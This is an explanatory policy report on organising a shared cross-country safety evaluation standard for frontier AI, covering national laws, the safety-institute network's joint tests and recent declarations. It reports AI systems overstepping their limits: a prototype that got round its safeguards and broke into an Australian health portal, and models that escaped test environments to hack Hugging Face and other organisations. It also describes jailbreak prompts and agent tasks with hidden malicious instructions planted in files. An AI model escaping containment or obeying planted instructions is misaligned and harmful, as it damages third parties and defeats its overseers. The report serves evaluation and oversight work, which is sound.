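# How a Shared AI Safety Evaluation Standard Across Countries Could Be Organised

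## What is a shared AI safety evaluation standard, and what problem would it solve?

A shared AI safety evaluation standard is a single set of requirements, used by more than one jurisdiction, for testing AI models. A jurisdiction is a territory with its own power to make and enforce rules: a country, a US state, or the European Union where it acts as one. The standard would cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American and Chinese companies build most of these models and offer them to customers in many countries. As of December 2026, each jurisdiction decides for itself whether anyone must test such a model, who does the testing and what happens after a bad result. In late November, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for greater international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight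 ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

### The basic terms

A safety evaluation is a test or structured study of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Others start from a particular threat. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp and has advised the EU and UK governments, described how researchers take historical data on, say, biological weapons and then measure how much an AI model adds to what a malicious person could already do. The evaluator, the body that runs the test, may be the developer, a government institute or an independent third party.

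A standard is an agreed written description of how to do something. A safety evaluation standard would specify which dangers to test for, under what conditions, and how to report the findings. A standard carries no penalty of its own. A regulation is a rule that a public authority can enforce, and it may refer to a standard. Certification is a formal statement, usually from a body other than the maker, that a product meets a particular standard.

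The EU's arrangements show how the first two fit together. The AI Act is a regulation, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign, sets out steps that satisfy it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, explains that a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

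### Three depths of sharing

Two countries can share a little or a great deal of an evaluation, and a hypothetical test helps show the difference. Suppose testers build a sealed copy of a hospital's computer network, with a patient database behind several layers of protection. They give an AI model ordinary hacking software, eight hours and no human help, and count how often it copies the database in 50 attempts.

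If the two countries share only the method, each runs this test itself. Country A's testers count 19 successes and Country B's count 17. Each country still has to do all its own testing, but neither has to design its own test, and each knows what the other's number means.

If the two countries share the result, Country A runs the test and Country B accepts the finding of 19 successes in 50 without repeating it. Country B still decides for itself whether that result is acceptable. Country A might tolerate it because the developer watches accounts for signs of hacking. Country B, where hospitals run older software, might require the developer to block such requests before release. Lawyers call this arrangement mutual acceptance of results.

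If the two countries share the decision, Country A rules that the developer may release the model on condition that it monitors accounts, and Country B treats that ruling as its own. This arrangement, called mutual recognition, saves the most work, but Country B also gives up the most control because it accepts Country A's judgement of how much danger to hospitals to allow.

Something like the first two depths is already visible in AI policy. Under a memorandum of understanding between the UK and Australia, the two countries' AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI, will work together on best practice for testing, which is a start on a shared method. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has suggested going further. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a digest of the committee's final report by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes the suggestion that companies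 training models offshore could meet Australian evaluation requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, which would amount to accepting foreign results.

Shared decisions face a stronger objection. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. A country that holds to that principle can use other countries' test findings quite freely, but it cannot easily adopt their decisions about which risks are acceptable.

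### One model in five places

A hypothetical model from a large American company might take 2 × 10^26 operations to train. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The figure is a total for the whole training run, though some writers mistake it for a speed because of its usual abbreviation, FLOPs. Legislators use this total as a rough and contested indicator of how capable a model will be.

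The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The company must then meet the Act's safety duties unless the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, grants a waiver. Kodama and Chen add that signatories of the Code must have qualified outside evaluators test a new frontier model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one, and that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since August 2026.

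The US federal government can ask for tests, but no general law compels them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for access before release, and that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The government does have blunter powers, such as the export control directive it used on 12 June to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

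California also regulates the same company. Its law SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, and puts stricter duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must assess catastrophic risks, publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Outside testing is optional, and the final text requires only that a developer disclose whether it used any.

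The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the best-known testing bodies, but the country has no frontier AI law to support it. AISI evaluates models with developers' voluntary cooperation, which the parliamentary committee noted does not guarantee access before release or action when AISI and a company disagree. In October 2026, ministers tabled a clause to a cyber security bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece opposed to the idea, interpreted the clause as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported the government's milder description, which was that ministers wanted to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to come later.

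Australia has not yet legislated, but on 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would introduce mandatory protections for frontier AI companies, including a duty to allow independent evaluation, backed by a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law or start date, and that it is still unclear whether training compute, capability, revenue or some other measure will decide which companies are covered. Officials told Information Age that the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

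If the invented model were smaller, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU's duties would still apply. The model would not bring its developer under California's SB 53, because that law's threshold is ten times the EU's. Little would change with the UK and US federal governments, since participation there depends on agreement. Nobody can say how the smaller model would be treated in Australia.

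The laws also begin to apply at different stages. The EU's duties cover models that a company deploys in the EU, while California's begin when a company starts a large enough training run, whether or not it ever sells the result. An incident in Australia shows why the timing matters. In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model got round its safeguards during training and broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day. A rule that applied only once OpenAI offered the model to Australian customers would have come too late. Any useful test would have had to happen months earlier, in another country.

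SB 53 and the EU Code also differ on which dangers to test for. Both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their operators' control. The Code adds harmful manipulation of people, while SB 53 adds models that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own. A developer that tested for only one list would have gaps under the other, but the lists overlap enough that most of the work would count under both if regulators allowed it.

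CSIS found more agreement than this might suggest. The nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks it compared all include four obligations: developers must write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. But CSIS found no consistent position on independent testing, which is mostly what a shared evaluation standard would cover. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, California's added one in July 2025 and then removed it, and Illinois recently approved a law that makes outside evaluation compulsory.

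### What separate regimes cost

Four complaints recur about this state of affairs, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

The problem most often cited is repeated testing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardising the evaluations behind different countries' rules would let companies cut costs and operate across borders more easily, and would help new firms enter the market, but it gives no figures. As a rough estimate, if each of the five jurisdictions wanted the 20 business days that the EU Code recommends, and they tested one after another, a release would be delayed by 100 business days, or about five months. Regulators would probably test at the same time instead, and the burden would then fall on the staff answering five sets of questions. This is mostly hypothetical for now, because only the EU, of the five,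 has anything close to a legal requirement for outside testing.

Better data exist on release delays in general. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, studied 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. According to a Croatian report on the study, tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, developers delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. The EU got the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 71 days late.

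The headline of Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) indicates that privacy law was the chief obstacle, so these figures don't measure the effect of separate safety tests. The AI Act is too recent for the study to have captured much of its effect. A shared safety evaluation standard would have left most of those 68 cases unchanged.

In the study, the obstacles appear to be greater in the EU than in the UK, although the two have similar data protection laws descended from the same European regulation. The study attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. Two jurisdictions can evidently have nearly the same legal text and still treat the same product differently. If that holds for safety tests too, a common standard will do little unless regulators also agree on how to interpret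 it.

Some repetition is useful. According to Axios, the EU's approach emphasises several independent verifications to avoid relying on companies' own assessments. If a second team in another country runs the hospital test and finds 40 successes where the first found 19, the repeat was worth doing. The difficulty is keeping such checks while removing duplicate requests, such as five offices asking for the same table in five formats.

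The second problem is the strain on the small number of people who can do the work. *A five-step roadmap* counts 11 jurisdictions, including the EU, India and Singapore, that have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and all of them need staff whom AI companies would also like to hire. Canal told Axios that several times a British official working with his firm had suddenly resigned and taken a job at OpenAI. When Australia announced its plan, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the testers would come from and how anyone would know they were capable.

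One contractor's recollection and one professional body's question make a shortage of evaluators believable but don't measure it. The British government's behaviour also suggests a shortage. It promised AISI an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and at the start of December it offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Countries would have little use for that offer if each could easily staff its own institute. Pooling would stretch the supply of evaluators further, but it would also leave more countries dependent on the competence of a few teams.

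The third problem is that results can't be compared, though it is easier to show how this happens than what harm it does. What a test finds depends heavily on the evaluators' access and resources. Under the EU Code, evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include its internal signals, the text of its reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards, as well as enough documentation, time, computing power and staff. In the hospital network example, a team with the minimally safeguarded version and a month to prepare might record 30 break-ins in 50 attempts, while a team with the public version and two days might record three. If the teams had tested different models, a minister could not tell from their reports which model was more dangerous, even though both teams had measured correctly.

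Documented evidence of this problem concerns companies more than countries. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that British MPs heard that developers apply different safety thresholds, judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, and give independent evaluators no guaranteed access. It is reasonable to infer that national institutes with unequal access will produce findings that are just as hard to compare.

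Comparable results can still be wrong. *A five-step roadmap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, on how current evaluations fail to predict a model's performance in practice, because scores are inflated or the test environment differs from the conditions of use. If eleven institutes all adopted one flawed test, their results would agree but all be wrong. This is an argument against standardising early, especially against fixing the content of tests. It is a much weaker argument against common rules on access, time and reporting, which would help evaluators whatever test they ran.

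The last problem is that governments are tempted to keep rules light to attract developers, or at least to avoid driving them away. In December 2026 an interviewer asked Jonathan Reynolds, the UK Business Secretary, whether the law could force developers to allow independent tests. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that he said Britain might then lose access to frontier models, and that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having all the companies and no regulation. Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year* reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in July that trying to legislate for every risk could mean missing out on investment altogether. A year earlier Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had recommended against mandatory guardrails because it feared they would discourage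 innovation. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes this position as part of the country's earlier preference for voluntary instruments.

The fear is well documented, but the evidence on whether it is justified is mixed. The GovAI figures show that companies do sometimes hold products back from places with stricter rules, Meta most of all, with 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed the EU Code's safety chapter, including its provisions on outside evaluators, and still sell in Europe. Australia moved from voluntary guidance to a plan for mandatory duties within about a year, after an incident that embarrassed its government. Governments can evidently resist the pull towards light rules, at least when something has just gone wrong.

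Reynolds also argued that frontier development happens first in the United States and then in China, so no country can legislate for it alone. He meant this as a reason for caution about national law, but it supports common rules about as well, since a developer gains less by avoiding one country if the next asks for the same tests. The argument holds only if enough large markets take part, and it weakens quickly if the developers' home countries stay out.

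### Three designs

Proposals for organising a shared standard follow three main designs. The first replaces the national regimes with a common one. The second is a sector-by-sector approach, in which countries first unify their rules for AI in one field, such as medicine or banking, and leave the rest of their law alone. The third is an opt-in parallel scheme, which keeps the national regimes and adds a common one that binds only the developers or states that choose to join.

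## What have governments agreed to share so far, and who is missing?

Any of these designs would build on existing cooperation. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have since published three joint tests and agreed on some general rules for testing. In the autumn of 2026, two overlapping groups of governments signed declarations calling for common standards.

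### The network of institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network adopted its current name in late 2025, dropping the word "safety", and Britain's AISI has coordinated it during 2026. Its published work concerns shared methods, which are the shallowest level of sharing.

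In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points that the members had agreed on at a meeting in San Diego. Most are standard practice in careful laboratory science. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat it. They should choose between measuring a model's best possible performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to match. They should check for errors, for instance by reading transcripts, and estimate how uncertain their results are. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and give headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. Tests should also take account of different languages and cultures.

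The eight points would help in the hospital example, where the model succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts. An estimate of uncertainty would put its true success rate between about 26% and 52%, so a second country's count of 17 wouldn't mean the two results disagree. But the points don't specify the number of attempts, the time limit, the hacking tools or the dangers to test for, so two institutes could follow all eight and still run tests with little in common.

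The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm
- what to measure first when money and staff are short
- how much to publish when details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability
- how flexible a template for reports should be
- how to test whole AI systems, with their tools and safeguards, as well as the models inside them

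In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for third-party evaluators in four parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, keeping evaluations comparable, drawing out a model's full ability (elicitation), and running and logging the tests. Individual institutes also published papers on three of the open questions. Singapore's covered testing whole systems, France's covered priorities, and Canada's argued that evaluators should be as open as possible and withhold only sensitive material, such as biological or hacking test sets. The announcement listed no paper on risk models or report templates.

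### Three joint tests

The members published their three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and in each they focused more on how to test models than on how the models scored. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first, a pilot. Singapore AISI reports that the members tested the same model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented their approaches so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results.

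The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore led it with Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The institutes prepared more than 6,000 prompts in nine languages besides English, including Cantonese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the prompts on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third AI model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and native speakers at the national institutes marked the responses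 by hand.

Human markers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, though all results were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

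The AI judge often disagreed with the human markers. The gap was more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and it was widest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). When they disagreed, the model had usually opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test. The model recommended legal advice but also explained that the hair must include the root and that storage mattered. The AI judge accepted this response because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

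Better judges might close that gap, but they would not have solved a problem Canada's institute had. Its staff marked the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian copyright in Eliot's work expired at the start of 2016, so the request was lawful in Canada and the prompt did not test for infringement. It would still have been a fair test in a country with longer protection. The same prompt can therefore test different things in different countries, at least when the harm is breaking a law. The problem should be smaller for dangers such as nerve agents, which depend much less on local rules.

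The third exercise moved from chat to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The United Kingdom led a strand on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran its tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the other strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For this strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful. In others, the user made an innocent request that either led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions or was vague enough to go wrong, such as a request to send information to a contact who shares a name with someone else. The tools only imitated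 real software, so a failed test harmed nobody.

The agents did much worse than the chat models had. Human markers passed 46% of one agent's tasks on average and 23% of the other's. These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail a harmless task by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in an execution failure. Each figure also comes from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

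Seah and colleagues report that human markers also disagreed with each other, sometimes about whether the same record of an agent's actions showed harm. Institutes disagreed on whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without first making it anonymous. Some markers forced every case into pass or fail, while others readily set a case aside as impossible to assess. The AI judges disagreed with the human markers on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

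In a side experiment, South Korea's institute varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each step. It found no significant difference in the agents' behaviour. Evaluators in different countries may therefore not need to agree on every setting in a common standard, though the institute tested only one model on one set of tasks.

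These exercises don't fully show whether two countries would get the same result from the same test, because Singapore ran most of the tests itself. Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese parts of the second exercise, and France and South Korea ran variations in the third, but full independent repeats were rare. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published records in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Eight of the ten members ran models at some point, but the records show no sign that Canada or Kenya did.

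Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, so it helped decide what to test. But the lead institute ran those tasks, and the scoring followed a framework designed elsewhere. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of work caused the scoring errors, and they cannot tell whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Even so, a country that has only translated tasks and marked answers is poorly placed to check another country's results.

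The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after it. If they missed none, no published joint test covers a model released since July 2025, so none covers any frontier model on sale in December 2026.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

The institutes' work is technical and mostly quiet. Heads of government became involved in September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems broke into real computer networks. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement with 22 signatures (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation with enough access to the model. They ask governments to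 coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution for AI.

Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, and that the statement creates no agency, no thresholds and no mandatory testing. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, criticised the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He said the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer attacks. He is probably right about the speed, but his alternative is open mainly to Brussels and Washington. It offers little to Kenya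 or Moldova, whose presidents signed the Call and whose laws give them much less power over foreign developers.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) followed on 9 November, after a remote meeting of governments and companies called by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. It contains three promises that bear directly on a shared standard. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards, tools and methods. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which might hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results.

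Two of these promises depend on questions the institutes left open in February. A standardised format needs a report template, and the network's members had not agreed how flexible one should be. Publishing "non-sensitive" findings requires a way to tell sensitive information from harmless information, which they had not settled either, although Canada's paper has since proposed an answer. The declaration mentions the network as a body that could help make results comparable, so the same institutes may well end up settling these questions.

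The commitments vary in strength. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company that gives evaluators little access today could reasonably claim to comply already. They promise more firmly to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, which would at least cover the stage when OpenAI's prototype broke into the Australian health portal.

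Under the declaration, signatories are to comply with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Each state decides which standards apply, but the word "recognized" would let it adopt one written by someone else. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, and the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. Britain plans to raise the subject during its G20 presidency in 2027.

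Published lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which relays an announcement from the Canadian prime minister's office, leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds the company Sakana AI and four civil society groups. The declaration is open to new signatories, so the lists may date from different times. According to both, neither the United States nor China signed. BetaKit reports that Google and Meta did not sign either.

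Setting the two lists of signatories beside the network's membership shows how loosely the three efforts fit together.

| Network member | Signed the Call for Control | Signed the Paris Declaration (Dutch list) | Ran models in a joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No record |
| EU | Yes, by the Commission's president | No | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | Yes |
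| Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No record |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No | No | Yes, in the pilot |

Canada is the only member that signed both texts, and it has no record of running a model in the joint tests. Singapore, which did most of the testing, is not on the Paris list. But a missing signature is weak evidence of opposition. The EU is also absent from the Paris list, even though its AI Act already imposes more on developers than the declaration does.

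The absences of the United States and China matter more because most frontier models come from those two countries. The United States is partly involved, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris and its government remains a member of the network. China is missing from all three efforts, and no Chinese developer appears on the Dutch list.

### What rivals could share

One way to deal with this is to have different groups of states write different kinds of standard, rather than look for a single group that could agree on everything. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three groupings and matches each to the kinds of standard it could plausibly write. It rates them on responsiveness (how quickly they could write and revise a standard), legitimacy and technical expertise.

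| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states: the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US and the EU | High | Low | High | Management processes; testing and measurement | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes that build trust | Plans for responding to incidents |
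| All states, through the existing international standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Terminology; how systems connect | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

The paper assigns standards to different groups of countries because some standards depend more on shared values than others. A safety threshold defines how much danger is acceptable, so governments that accept similar levels of risk would set it. Rivals that distrust each other can still agree on what to do after an accident. Shared vocabulary is most useful when it is used as widely as possible, so it best suits the AI committee run jointly by ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations. That committee had 39 participating members in 2024, including China, but it typically revises a standard only every five years. The groups can work in parallel, and like-minded states could later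 submit their standards to the ISO/IEC committee.

These ratings are judgements, and interpretability is an odd example, since the same paper reports that the US standards agency thought the subject needed more basic science first. The first grouping is also out of date. It assumes that the United States would write testing standards with its allies, but the United States did not take part in the third joint test and signed neither of the autumn's texts. The other ten could still set thresholds and enforce them in their own markets, though mostly for models built elsewhere.

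GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also finds American and Chinese proposals that set the threshold for the most powerful models at about 10^26 training operations. The article goes too far in describing the four risks as undisputed, since California's SB 53 leaves out manipulation. Governments that agree on a danger would still have to agree on how to test for it.

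A more detailed set of proposals came from China in November 2026. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led a report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed, as did people from the British Standards Institution and several European groups. It represents the writers' views and no government's position. It recommends that countries coordinate in five areas:

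- safety evaluations that produce comparable evidence which others can review
- verification that developers keep their safety commitments
- incident reporting and joint response
- the governance of agents and open models
- help for countries with less capacity to test

The first item is close to what the Paris signatories want. It would require more cooperation between rivals than the 2024 paper described as likely, because it has evaluation where that paper had incident plans. The item is easier to reconcile with the paper if China and the United States share comparable results but each keeps its own threshold. The previous year's report in the series, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), focused on a UN-centred framework, so the newer report is more practical.

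The United States and China have a much narrower agreement. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the dialogue's next exchange due by November. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot."

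The 2024 paper expected roughly this of the second grouping, and there is good reason to share incidents first. If the United States told China that a model had succeeded in 19 of 50 hacking attempts, it would reveal how good the model was. Sharing the test itself could be worse, particularly for biological weapons, where a detailed protocol might teach the reader something dangerous. A warning that an agent has escaped reveals less, and the sender benefits if the other side can help contain the damage.

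A channel still needs some agreement about what should be shared through it. GCSP suggests defining a critical incident to include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards and a significant loss of control. It proposes that companies report such incidents within about 72 hours, the period already set by New York's law.

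## Could one regime replace the national ones?

Everything governments have agreed so far, including the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, leaves each government in charge at home. A common regime that replaced the national ones would take over testing frontier models and judging the results, so a developer would deal with one authority instead of five.

Replacing the national regimes with one requires a legal basis that courts in every participating place will uphold. Participants must also hand over powers, such as demanding access to a model or fining its developer, and stop using those powers themselves. One body has to enforce the rules, because regulators can apply nearly the same text differently, as the EU and the UK have done with data protection. The regime also needs a rule that settles in advance whether outvoted members must obey, may leave or can block a decision.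 The EU has all of this for general-purpose models. The United States could have it if Congress passed a law. The world as a whole has very little of it.

### The European Union's single enforcer

The EU's treaties allow it to make laws for its single market, and a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. Governments adopt most such laws by qualified majority, which requires the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. A state that loses the vote can challenge the law in the EU's Court of Justice, but it can't exempt itself.

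The Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office does the work. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

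National authorities still do most of the oversight of AI systems built for a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants. They can ask the AI Office for help when they need information about the underlying model. National security also remains with governments because the Act does not cover it, so a member state can test a frontier model for its own intelligence services without EU permission.

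The EU had two advantages that other places lack. Its courts and treaties already existed, and its members had practically no frontier model laws of their own to give up.

The first serious use of the new powers may concern models that companies were still testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), a testing partner had set up the environment wrongly and given Claude real internet access. The Commission sent both companies requests for information and had received their replies by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open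 formal proceedings in December or January, though a spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market, and some lawyers conclude that it therefore doesn't cover a company's internal tests. But Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks, including those that come from developing them. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In October a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a position between the two, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened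 with Hugging Face.

The official's reading would give the Commission a case, but it is a poor basis for safety testing because the duty to assess a model would begin only after the model had escaped. Another way to reconcile the two provisions would be to apply Article 55 to the development of models that a company later sells, and the exemption to prototypes that it never releases. The Act would then not cover a prototype that broke into a hospital network but never went on sale. The EU has settled who enforces the rules, but its courts may have to decide how early in a model's development the enforcer can act.

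With a single enforcer, political pressure on one body can also affect enforcement in every country. Bloomberg notes that the investigations could raise tensions with Donald Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. If 27 authorities each had their own case, the others could continue when one came under pressure, but most would have far fewer staff for a case of this size.

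### The American attempt

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Trump administration has tried to achieve something similar without a new law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state rules. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. Colorado rewrote its law, the most prominent one at issue, before a court could rule on it, so the dispute over that law did not settle the question.

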